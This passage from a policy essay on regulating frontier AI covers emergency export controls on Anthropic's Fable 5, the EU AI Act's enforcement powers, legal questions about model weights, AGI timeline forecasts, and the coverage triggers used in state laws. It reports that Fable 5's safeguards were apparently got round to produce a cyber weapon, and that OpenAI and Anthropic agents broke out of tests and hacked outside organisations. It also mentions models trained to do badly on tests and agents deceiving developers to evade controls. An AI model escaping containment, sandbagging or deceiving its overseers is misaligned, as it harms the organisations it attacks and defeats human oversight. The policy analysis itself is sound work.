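The majority's reasoning could apply widely, because every developer that updates its own models can influence them. The cases also show how slowly courts move compared with officials. Anthropic waited more than six months for the appeals ruling. The export controls lasted 19 days, so a challenge that took as long would have finished well after the controls ended.

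### The case for acting in days

David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, defended the export controls. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes his account, in which a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government showed that it could get past Fable 5's safeguards and produce a working cyber weapon. In that account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and used export controls only when the company refused. A senior official told Politico that they had spent hours "begging" Anthropic to cooperate.

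If Sacks is right about the danger, waiting even a few weeks could have been disastrous. Export controls also gave the government some bargaining power, since Anthropic accepted conditions on future models that no statute required.

Anthropic disputes the facts in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), which describes the technique as little more than asking the model to read particular code and fix its flaws. The company says this turned up a few minor, known flaws that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders made a similar point in an open letter.

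Independent testers could settle much of this disagreement by using Amazon's technique on Fable 5, giving GPT-5.5 the same code, and counting how many serious, previously unknown flaws each model found and could exploit. If Fable 5 did much better, the government had good reason to act quickly. If the results were similar, the shutdown did little to stop attackers, who could have used GPT-5.5, while taking a useful tool away from defenders.

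The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* defends the June order. It praises the government benchmark as the foundation a workable mandatory system would need, and a stronger one than Biden's 2023 order on AI. The benchmark could also follow the capability frontier without new legislation, since a model's measured ability determines whether the order covers it. But it measures only hacking, so it would miss a model that was mediocre at hacking and dangerously good at biology.

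### What speed costs

The government published no standard, so it could not easily show that it had treated companies equally. It reportedly had no plans to impose export controls on other models with comparable hacking ability. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the action against Anthropic as proof that the Pentagon had been right to cut ties with the company. The government also limited GPT-5.6, which weakens the claim that it singled Anthropic out, but OpenAI had to delay a launch, while Anthropic had to withdraw a product already in use.

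Secret decisions about early access could also favour the president's allies. Conner imagines an administration that approves the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and rejects the Democratic National Committee. Nobody has shown that this happened, but outsiders couldn't rule it out while the list of partners was secret.

Heath argues that large developers may like this arrangement. If they help design the framework and choose the partners, they can shape the rules in their favour, and smaller companies without contacts in Washington will find it harder to compete. This could explain why the industry's reaction to the June order was muted. Heath wrote before the shutdown of Fable 5, which showed that the government could hurt a leading developer as well as protect it.

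The next administration can undo an executive order immediately. Trump revoked Biden's 2023 order on AI on his first day back in office, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the June 2026 order then gave agencies some similar tasks. Developers can't plan around rules that disappear and return, and agencies struggle to keep expert staff.

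The more institutions depend on AI, the more harm a shutdown does. In June 2026, most of Anthropic's customers could switch to one of its older models or to a competitor, but a hospital that had reorganised its work around Fable 5 could hardly have done so at 90 minutes' notice. Emergency powers are therefore better suited to a dangerous new capability than to risks that grow with adoption.

### The power that European lawmakers granted in advance

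The European Union gave the European Commission the power to restrict AI models before it needed to restrict one. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act has let the Commission evaluate general-purpose models, limit their access to the European market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*).

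The Commission has to give a company a hearing before fining it, whereas Commerce did not have to give Anthropic one. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel or change the fine. The European procedure is also harder for new officials to reverse, because the Parliament and the Council would have to amend the Act.

But the procedure is slower. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had broken out of tests and hacked other organisations. By mid-October, the Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they contain and test their models. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month, according to Reuters. That was more than four months after the disclosures, and an investigation does not by itself restrict a model.

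The powers may not cover the incidents. According to *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (The Next Web, 2026), some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers this kind of testing. If they are right, European lawmakers granted a quick power in time but made it too narrow to apply to unreleased models. The first investigations will test this argument and show how long the Commission takes to impose a restriction when a company objects.

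### Open weights and the Constitution

The Trump administration's framework apparently leaves out open-weight models, including the Chinese ones that many American startups use. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) argues that the government should review them too. A president who tried to stop an American developer from publishing weights would face a free-speech dispute, because the First Amendment makes it very hard for the government to ban a publication in advance.

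Lawyers disagree about whether weights are speech. *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) argues that programmers use source code to express ideas to one another, while weights mostly tell a machine what to do. Another article in Lawfare argues that language models have a strong claim to count as pure speech because they model human expression. If they do, the government would have to show that any restriction had a compelling reason and went no further than necessary.

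The closest precedent comes from the 1990s fight over encryption. In 1999 a panel of federal appeals judges ruled against the government's export licence requirement for publishing encryption source code. The court withdrew the opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, and the government loosened its rules before the rehearing. The case also concerned source code, so on Rozenshtein's view it would have little bearing on model weights.

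A licensing system might survive even if weights are speech. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a state could require approval of films before screening only if the censor acted quickly, took any ban to court and had to prove its case there. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing of weights, whether or not weights turn out to be speech.

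The president would also need a suitable statute. The Supreme Court expects clear authorization from Congress before an agency claims a new power of great economic and political importance, and a general ban on publishing weights would probably require such authorization. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) concludes that the court's recent rulings leave only a narrow path to regulating open models. Even for closed models, Rozenshtein doubts that letting a foreigner use a model on American servers is an export. The House passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export controls to such remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it.

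Acting quickly is of little use once a model's weights are public, because no order can recall the copies people have downloaded. Khawam thinks export controls can still help with open models, but only at the right chokepoints. A restriction on publication would have to come before release, when the constitutional objection is strongest.

### Keeping the speed and limiting the abuse

Conner accepts that a president may need to restrict a dangerous model, and Anthropic itself supports a power to block unsafe deployments if a statute sets out a fair and transparent process. They disagree with the administration mainly about who should check such a decision and when. The Atlantic Council proposes requiring a written finding of broad, ongoing harm before any shutdown, with a copy sent to congressional committees within 48 hours. The shutdown would expire after 30 days unless officials presented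 new evidence.

A 30-day limit would not have shortened the Fable 5 shutdown, which ended on day 19. It might have weakened the government's position in the negotiations, since Anthropic would have known it could wait for the restriction to expire. American courts already use a shorter limit in emergencies. When a federal judge issues a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, the order normally expires within 14 days unless the judge extends it for good cause. If a model restriction worked the same way, officials could still switch off a model on a Friday evening, but they would have to persuade a judge within two weeks to keep it off. The judge could examine classified evidence in private.

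Public criteria would make unequal treatment easier to detect. The Atlantic Council wants the government to publish which capabilities trigger a review, how severe a flaw must be and how a company can appeal, while keeping some technical details secret. A statute could also require officials to run the same test on comparable models before they renew an order. Under such a statute, if GPT-5.5 had produced the same results as Fable 5 in June 2026, officials would have had to restrict it too or explain why not.

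The Atlantic Council would also separate the people who judge a model from those who restrict it. Commerce could enforce a restriction only after the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests models, made a written finding. This would make it harder to punish a company for political reasons, but the centre has too little money and no confirmed director, so it might take weeks to do what Commerce did in a day. Congress could let Commerce act first and require the centre's finding within, say, five days. Companies might also stop showing their models to testers whose reports could shut them down, so access would have to be compulsory.

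Conner suggests letting Congress override a restriction, but the president could veto the override, and Congress would then need two-thirds of both chambers to prevail. In 2019, Congress voted to end Trump's declared emergency at the Mexican border, but Trump vetoed the resolution and the emergency continued. If a restriction instead lapsed unless Congress voted to extend it, the president would bear the burden of winning votes. Congress might then fail to agree in time and let a necessary restriction lapse, so it would probably be better for a court to decide the first renewals and for Congress to vote only on restrictions that last several months.

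## How short AGI timelines change the answer

A law that takes three years to pass and apply will be in force long before AGI arrives if AGI is 20 years away, but will probably come too late if AGI is two years away. What lawmakers should do now therefore depends partly on forecasts, and forecasters disagree about both what counts as AGI and when it will arrive.

### What forecasters expect

In the Asterisk essay of November 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo gave 2030 as his median date for strong AGI, meaning the year by which he thought it as likely as not to have arrived. Thomas Larsen's median was 2033 and Eli Lifland's was 2035. When they published *AI 2027* seven months earlier, Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and the other two both had 2031.

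Their forecasts moved earlier again in 2026, at least for a nearer milestone they call the Automated Coder. This is an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for it from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August the group moved its forecasts slightly earlier again, and judged that real progress was 70% to 90% as fast as in *AI 2027*.

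One of the group's methods is simple enough to work through by hand. Coding uplift is the number of times faster that engineers work with AI than without it. Kokotajlo put it at 2 in August 2026 and assumed that an Automated Coder would mean an uplift of about 20. He also assumed that the uplift minus one doubles every five months. It then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes

5 × log₂(19) ≈ 21 months

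and gives a date of about May 2028. The inputs are soft, however. One METR study had found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought those numbers too low, while Anthropic's employees put theirs at 4 in a survey last spring. Brendan Halstead, another author of the update, thought the group's full model was overconfident and lowered its 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%. All these forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, so they do not predict what will happen if governments slow it down.

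Two founders of Google DeepMind have given even shorter timelines. Demis Hassabis said in October that he expected AGI within two to three years, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026). He defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, and has suggested testing for it by seeing whether an AI that knew only what people knew in 1911 could derive general relativity. In November his co-founder Shane Legg provisionally gave a 65% chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). Minimal AGI can do the kinds of cognitive tasks that people typically can, a lower bar than matching top experts. A bill introduced in December 2026 that moved as quickly as California's SB 53 did would take effect only at the end of Legg's period.

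A much broader survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), gave later dates. Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2047. The 50% date moved to 2116 when the question was about automating every occupation, although the two questions mean nearly the same thing. The researchers answered in 2023, before the first reasoning models, so many have probably changed their minds since. But the 69-year gap is a good reason not to put much weight on any single date.

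Forecasters can also agree about test scores and still disagree about when AGI will arrive. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* contrasts Lifland with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, who has argued that AGI is decades away. A crucial difference between them is how informative they think benchmarks are about progress towards AGI.

### An illustrative model of lead time

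A simple model shows how much the forecasts matter. Suppose that strong AGI is equally likely to arrive in every year that it has not yet arrived, and that the median wait is m years. The chance that it still has not arrived then halves every m years. A law with a lead time of L years is in force first with probability

(1/2)^(L/m)

The table shows that SB 53 took 12 months to apply, while the AI Act took 40 months to enter into force and the Digital Omnibus took eight.

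| Median wait for AGI | 40-month lead time | 12-month lead time | 8-month lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 years | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| 4 years | 0.56 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| 2 years | 0.31 | 0.71 | 0.79 |

Cutting a law's lead time from 40 months to eight raises the chance that it will be in time by 11 percentage points if the median AGI timeline is 15 years, and by 48 points if it is two years. But if the median were six months, even a law with an eight-month lead time would have only a 40% chance of being in time. With timelines that short, a government would mostly have to use laws it already had.

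Long timelines do not remove the problem either. If the median forecast is 2047, as in the 2023 survey, there is still about a one-in-ten chance in the model that AGI arrives before a law that takes 40 months to apply. A lawmaker who thinks AGI is probably decades away can still want some protection against an early arrival.

The model's constant yearly chance of AGI is unrealistic, since most forecasters expect the chance to rise as AI improves. If everyone knew that AGI would arrive in exactly two years, a law that took eight months would always be in time and one that took 40 months never would. The model also counts time only from a law's proposal, so if a legislature first waits a year for better evidence, that year must be added to L. Finally, the model assumes that the danger begins with AGI, although AI agents were already hacking outside organisations in the summer of 2026.

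Its most important omission is the quality of the law. Suppose a 40-month process has a 90% chance of producing a law that works, while an eight-month process has only a 50% chance. If the median time to AGI is 15 years, the slow process has a 77% chance of producing a working law in time, against 48% for the fast one. If the median is two years, the fast process does better, by 40% to 28%. On these invented figures, the fast process is better only if the median is below about three years. The case for speed is weaker if a bad law does harm of its own, and stronger if legislators can repair it later.

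### Why recursive self-improvement matters

Recursive self-improvement could raise capability inside a company before adoption changes anywhere else. A developer can use a new model for its own research as soon as the model is good enough. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. If each model helped to build the next one much faster, the company could go through several generations while surveys of hospitals and courts showed nothing unusual, and a legislature that watched only adoption would get no warning.

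Narayanan and Kapoor expected AI's role in AI research to grow gradually, with no single moment when self-improvement begins. In its reply, the AI Futures Project agreed that there would be no sudden jump, but pointed out that continuous growth can still be extremely fast. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether the need for real-world data and experience would limit the speed.

### Evidence that AI research is speeding up

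In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues that most of a language model's intelligence comes from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text. He also argues that companies should compare perplexity when they set shared safety standards (Pachocki, 2026). Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is when predicting text it has not seen, expressed as the number of equally likely options that would leave it just as uncertain.

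OpenAI's figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same unseen sample of the company's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to these figures. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity had been falling by about 2% a year and is now falling by about 14%.

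This does not show that AI caused the acceleration. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a comment on the forum LessWrong, offers a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI had reportedly struggled for two years to scale up pretraining. Once it fixed the problem, it could apply two years of human research at once and use computing power it previously couldn't. If this is right, the pace should slow again when the backlog runs out.

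Pretraining loss also doesn't capture a lot of progress. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning, in which a developer rewards a model for good results after pretraining. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov) estimates that open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity have improved about half as fast as the best open-weight models. If the same holds for closed models, a regulator who watched only pretraining loss could miss about half of the progress.

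The best evidence about AI's contribution to AI progress is METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. A METR team spent 11 weeks at the company between August and October 2026, studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. The estimate covers well-defined tasks, and the team was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. But the estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the team analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when the team includes other companies' models.

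METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative, so outsiders have to take the 80% figure largely on trust.

A doubling of overall progress would mean that AI was helping researchers far more than twofold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. Models improve through bigger training runs and through better algorithms. Suppose that each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. To get from two units to four while training runs still contribute one, algorithms have to contribute three. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and AI assistance does not provide more of it. If labour and experiments matter equally, progress in algorithms grows with the square root of labour, so tripling it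 takes

3² = 9

times as much labour. Cotra estimates four to nine times at first, and perhaps ten by now, because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about 12. If the acceleration goes on compounding, Cotra writes, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

These numbers are hard to reconcile with an earlier private estimate by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, cited by the AI Futures Project, that AI made research labour only 1.7 times as productive. On the same assumptions, algorithms would improve about 1.3 times as fast (the square root of 1.7), and overall progress would be only about 15% faster, which is close to the bottom of METR's range. Either AI became much more helpful within a few months, or Greenblatt's estimate was too low, or AI explains less of the acceleration than METR thinks.

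The LessWrong user nostalgebraist has another explanation for Anthropic's acceleration. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same only in late 2025. Each company sped up once, so Anthropic may have got the same benefit from reasoning models later. This would also fit with METR's estimate being lower when it includes other companies. If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic's models should keep improving at their new pace, whereas self-improvement should make that pace keep increasing.

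### What agents could not do in August

Most of METR's evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, but the agents' papers that expert reviewers rejected came from a test of open-ended research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent the central question of an unpublished paper that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, extra computing power for experiments and access to the web. The researchers who had spent months on the question then graded its paper as they would a conference submission.

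They did this for two papers, with an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors scored the results 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both. The agents proposed sensible hypotheses, much like the authors' own, but dismissed them after tests on small or artificial datasets. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half their model budget unspent. When AI reviewers criticised the papers, the agents mostly added caveats instead of changing the research. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions failed in nearly all the same ways.

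Two papers are a small sample. The graders also knew they were reading AI-written work and may have preferred their own approach. Developers have since released stronger models. The AI Futures Project mentions preliminary results in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at judging which research ideas were promising, though only on tasks with checkable answers.

The rejections don't contradict METR's findings, since people at Anthropic can choose the research questions and leave the engineering to agents. This division of labor could speed up research a great deal without fully automating it. But people would still limit the pace, so runaway progress would be less likely.

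Chips could limit it too. Some new algorithms help only in very large training runs, so AI researchers with a fixed supply of chips might find fewer useful improvements than past progress suggests. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, thinks this is probably a small obstacle and wants AI companies to publish the data that would settle the question.

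### Acting early or acting robustly

Short timelines strengthen the case for frontier rules that take effect early. If AGI may arrive within a few years, a legislature does not have time to watch AI spread, diagnose the harm and then spend three years on a statute. If self-improvement happens inside a company, there may be no adoption to observe until very late. Mowshowitz (2026) thinks METR's findings point to possible recursive self-improvement as early as 2027 (*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). If it does come that soon, only duties on developers that apply within about a year would do much good.

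Everyday experience with AI would give little warning of AGI. In the Asterisk essay, both teams thought that AI might still fail to book a flight reliably in 2029, even if it beat human experts on most existing benchmarks. Voters and legislators could reasonably conclude from such failures that AGI was far away, even while AI was transforming research inside AI companies.

Uncertainty about when AGI will arrive is also a reason to favor measures that would help on any timeline. Kokotajlo pushed his median date for strong AGI back by two years within seven months of publishing *AI 2027*, and he has since brought his median for the Automated Coder forward by more than a year. A law that made sense for only one of those dates would have looked wrong for part of that time. Both teams agree that companies have not solved alignment, and that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned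 and give it too little power to cause a catastrophe. Controls on what AI agents can access inside a company would be worth having whether AGI came in 2028 or 2060.

Better information is also useful on any timeline, but even evaluators with inside access can disagree with a company about how near the danger is. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of July 2026 was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed an early-warning threshold. Anthropic wrote in the documents for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration, which requires progress at twice the earlier rate, plausibly because of AI. Cotra thinks Anthropic had already met that threshold. Requiring companies to give a government the data behind these judgments, in confidence,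 would narrow the disagreements years before anyone knew which forecast was right.

Urgency can also become an excuse for poor law. A legislature that believes it has two years may skip hearings, copy a draft from the companies it wants to regulate or give officials powers without a right of appeal. The law will probably remain even if AGI doesn't arrive. The people who forecast AGI are also not neutral, since executives have products and shares to sell and campaigners have a cause to promote. They may still be right, but their interests are a reason to ask for their data. For each duty, lawmakers could ask whether they would still want it if AGI were 20 years away. They would probably still want developers' internal models tested, but probably not a halt to training, so a halt needs much stronger evidence that the danger is close.

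Forecasts of AGI will stay uncertain until it arrives, so people who want no law can just as easily use that uncertainty as an excuse to keep asking for another year of evidence.

### What should change people's minds

Several of the disputes above should become clearer during 2027. The table's coding uplift figure comes from Kokotajlo's assumptions, under which uplift reaches 5 by June 2027.

| What to watch | Would favour early frontier rules | Would favour following adoption |
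|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pretraining loss | It keeps falling at the 2026 rate after any backlog of human research has run out | It returns to the slower pace of 2022–2025 |
| Anthropic's rate of progress | It keeps accelerating | It settles at its new pace |
| Agents' research papers | Experts accept them on many unpublished questions | Experts still reject them after several new generations of models |
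| Coding uplift in June 2027 | About 5 | Still about 2 |
| Research with a fixed supply of chips | Algorithms keep improving quickly | Progress slows until companies add chips |

None of these results alone would settle the matter. Agents might write excellent papers while a chip shortage kept progress slow, and a company might reach dangerous capabilities even if progress didn't speed up.

The risk of waiting for the results depends on whose timeline is right. If a legislature waited until June 2027 to see whether coding uplift had reached 5, and then passed a law as quickly as California passed SB 53, the law's requirements would take effect in June 2028. Under Kokotajlo's assumptions, the Automated Coder would have arrived a month earlier. If AGI is decades away, the same wait would do almost no harm and might produce a better law.

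## How a statute can be written to follow either pace

Legislators must specify whom a law covers even if they can't agree on when AGI will arrive. The trigger they choose for coverage largely determines whether the law follows the capability frontier or real-world adoption. Existing laws and bills use six kinds of trigger: training compute, tested capability, the developer's size or spending, the number of users, the type of use, and reported incidents.

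### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Developers of models above 10^23 operations have lighter duties on technical documentation and copyright, as CSIS explains. The threshold in California's SB 53 is 10^26 operations, and New York and Illinois chose the same figure.

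In May 2026 Epoch AI listed about 15 models trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 operations but only three above 10^26: Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5. CSIS concludes that SB 53 would in practice cover only xAI and OpenAI. But Epoch AI's figures are estimates, and SB 53 also covers any developer that has passed 10^26 without outsiders knowing.

A compute trigger follows the capability frontier. Its main advantage is that a developer can estimate the compute before training starts, so the law can apply before a dangerous model exists. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a 2024 paper by Charlie Bullock and colleagues, adds that compute is fairly easy to measure and verify.

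A fixed number goes out of date within a few years, and it can do so in two directions. As chips get cheaper, ordinary companies may train models above the line. As algorithms improve, very capable models may fit below it. Suppose that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability threefold each year. A capability that once took 10^26 operations would take 10^25 after

ln(10) / ln(3) ≈ 2.1 years

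A new model with that capability would then fall outside SB 53, although it would be just as dangerous.

American export controls on supercomputers went wrong in a similar way. In the 1990s, officials defined a supercomputer by how many millions of theoretical operations it could perform per second. Commercial computers soon passed the limit, and the Clinton administration had to raise it repeatedly. Eventually the measure itself became obsolete, and for several years the controls were ineffective at best.

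### Why compute has become a weaker guide to capability

Compute thresholds are based on the assumption that more training makes a more capable model. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, explains why that assumption has become less reliable. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a reasoning model that does better on many tasks when it has longer to reason. That reasoning uses inference compute, which a training threshold does not count. OpenAI also released o1-mini, a much smaller version that beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. It was almost certainly too small to be covered by SB 1047, the Californian bill that the governor vetoed that month. A few months later, o3-mini matched the full-sized o1 in both subjects.

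High compute does not guarantee high capability either. GPT-4.5 is one of the three models above 10^26 FLOP on Epoch AI's list, but it scored no higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index than the best model OpenAI already had.

Training compute has also become harder to define. When governments first proposed thresholds, pretraining used about 99% of a model's training compute. By mid-2025, industry observers thought that later stages such as reinforcement learning used 10% to 20%. The three state laws deal with this by counting reinforcement learning and fine-tuning along with the original run. They don't specify whether to count the compute a developer uses to generate synthetic training data, or a failed run that it restarts from an earlier point.

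How operations are counted can decide whether the law applies. Suppose a developer uses 7 × 10^25 operations for the original run, 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning and another 2 × 10^25 to generate synthetic data. The total is below the threshold without the synthetic data (9 × 10^25) and above it with the synthetic data (1.1 × 10^26). A developer that wanted to avoid the law would leave the synthetic data out. Two states could also disagree about whether the same model is covered.

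Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that the most powerful models of the next few years will probably exceed any compute threshold set today. They worry more that a fixed threshold will then cover too many ordinary models and waste the time of regulators who have few technical staff. Compute may still be useful as an early filter, since nobody can test a model before it exists.

### Tested capability

The AI Act's underlying test is whether a model has "high impact capabilities", which the European Commission can judge with benchmarks and other technical tools. Training compute above 10^25 operations only creates a presumption that a model meets this test. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. Annex XIII of the Act lists seven criteria for this, including the model's size, the quality of its training data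 and its test results.

An early draft of SB 1047 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and any model likely to perform as well as one trained with that much compute in 2024. Legislators later removed the capability test and added a minimum training cost of $100 million. These changes excluded efficient small models that the capability test would have covered, as well as models above the compute threshold that cost less than $100 million to train.

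A capability trigger can follow either proliferation or the frontier. A fixed level, such as the 2024 standard in that draft, follows proliferation. More developers can reach it each year, so the law would eventually cover small companies and university laboratories. That is reasonable if the level marks real danger, such as the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon. If legislators want to cover only the leading developers, the level has to rise with the best models. They could, for example, cover every model within ten points of the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, but the law would then depend on a private organisation's index.

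Capability triggers go out of date more slowly than compute triggers, although individual tests become too easy. Their main weakness is that developers can usually measure a capability only after training. Because finding a dangerous ability brings new duties, these triggers also give a company a reason to test less thoroughly or to train the model to do badly on the test. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider this incentive especially harmful because governments still learn most of what they know about frontier models from the companies.

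### Size and spending of the developer

SB 53 places its heaviest duties on "large" frontier developers, defined as those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Revenue comes from customers, so this test follows adoption more than capability. A laboratory funded by investors rather than customers could train the world's most capable model and still not count as large. It would have to report serious incidents, but would not have to adopt a safety framework or tell the state about risks from its internal use of the model.

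Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample law instead covers any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of general-purpose AI. They think that only five to ten American companies work at the frontier and that this group changes much more slowly than its models do. Legislators would therefore have to revise the trigger less often.

They also want the duties to cover the company's activities as a whole. A thief might steal a powerful training method that the company has not yet used in any model, an employee might sabotage its safety systems, or staff might combine an autonomous agent that lacks knowledge of pathogens with a weaker model that has it. Assessing models one at a time would not address any of these risks. American regulators often oversee banks as institutions because a mistake anywhere in a bank can make a safe product risky overnight, but they approve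 drugs individually because a finished pill does not change.

Regulating the company would also avoid disputes about what counts as a new model. A developer that constantly updates its models could report at regular intervals on any dangerous abilities it had found, and report major decisions in between.

One objection is that a company could divide its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts already know how to treat connected companies as one, and that the trick would be obvious in such a small industry. SB 53 addresses the problem by including affiliates' revenue in a company's total.

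A more serious objection is that the trigger misses dangerous models from smaller companies. Governor Gavin Newsom similarly warned, when he vetoed SB 1047, that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the largest ones. The Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly trained its R1 model for only $6 million, though CSIS notes that its total development cost seems to have been much higher. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach would not be enough if dangerous capabilities spread widely, and admit they have no very good answer. They recommend large investments in resilience, and argue that the leading companies would still need rules of their own.

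Spending is also hard to define. The sample law counts spending on research whose foreseeable aim is a model that can reason at least as well as a typical person. An accountant would have to decide how much of a chip designer's salary, or of a data centre that also serves customers, to count. And if AI makes research much cheaper, a company might reach the frontier for less than $1 billion a year.

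### Users and uses

Annex XIII of the AI Act also includes criteria based on a model's reach. A model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market once it is available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU, and the number of registered end users is a further criterion. The EU's Digital Services Act imposes extra duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about 10% of the population.

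User counts follow adoption. A threshold based on them stays meaningful as models improve, and the Commission can adjust the 45 million figure if the population changes. But the threshold can take effect too late, as the growth of companion chatbots showed, and user counts are a poor measure of how much people rely on a product. A company could also keep each count low by splitting its service into several apps or selling the model through other companies. The developer of an open-weight model may not know how many users it has.

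Other rules depend on the type of use. The AI Act's high-risk list includes systems that rank job applicants, assess people's creditworthiness or help judges apply the law. The list applies to a hospital, bank or court no matter how old or small its model is, so it follows adoption more directly than a user count does. It goes out of date when people find consequential uses that legislators did not foresee.

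A broad definition of use can cover too much. A Texas bill, HB 1709, would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that materially affects someone's access to a job, loan or other important service. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that a small business might have needed an assessment just to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the ad. But a narrow definition makes the law easy to avoid. If the law covers only systems that make the final decision, an employer can say its AI merely advises, even if managers accept every recommendation.

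### Reported incidents

Under current state laws, an incident triggers a duty to report. Legislators could also use incidents to decide who faces stricter rules, for instance by requiring an outside audit after two serious failures in a year. Incident triggers apply when harm occurs, whether it comes from a model still in testing or from one that millions of people use, so by themselves they follow neither capability nor adoption.

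The definition of an incident affects how early a state learns of a danger. California, New York and Illinois use nearly the same definition, under which a theft of model weights or a loss of control counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign spy copied a company's most dangerous model, the company would not have to report the theft under this clause until somebody got hurt. By then the state would have lost most of the time it could have used to prepare.

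Nobody was injured when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, so under these definitions the intrusion would probably count only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The definitions also exempt tests designed to produce such deception. The EU's Code of Practice is broader. It gives companies two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for certain other harms.

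An incident trigger does not need updating whenever models improve, but it depends on someone noticing the incident. A company can delay its duty by not investigating. New York and Illinois make this slightly harder by counting the time limit from when the company knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred.

### What the California, New York and Illinois laws require

After SB 1047 failed, state legislators moved from liability towards transparency, as the Carnegie Endowment observed in 2025. The three resulting laws share a template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must explain how they test for catastrophic risks, protect unreleased weights and manage risks from internal use. Before releasing a new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments.

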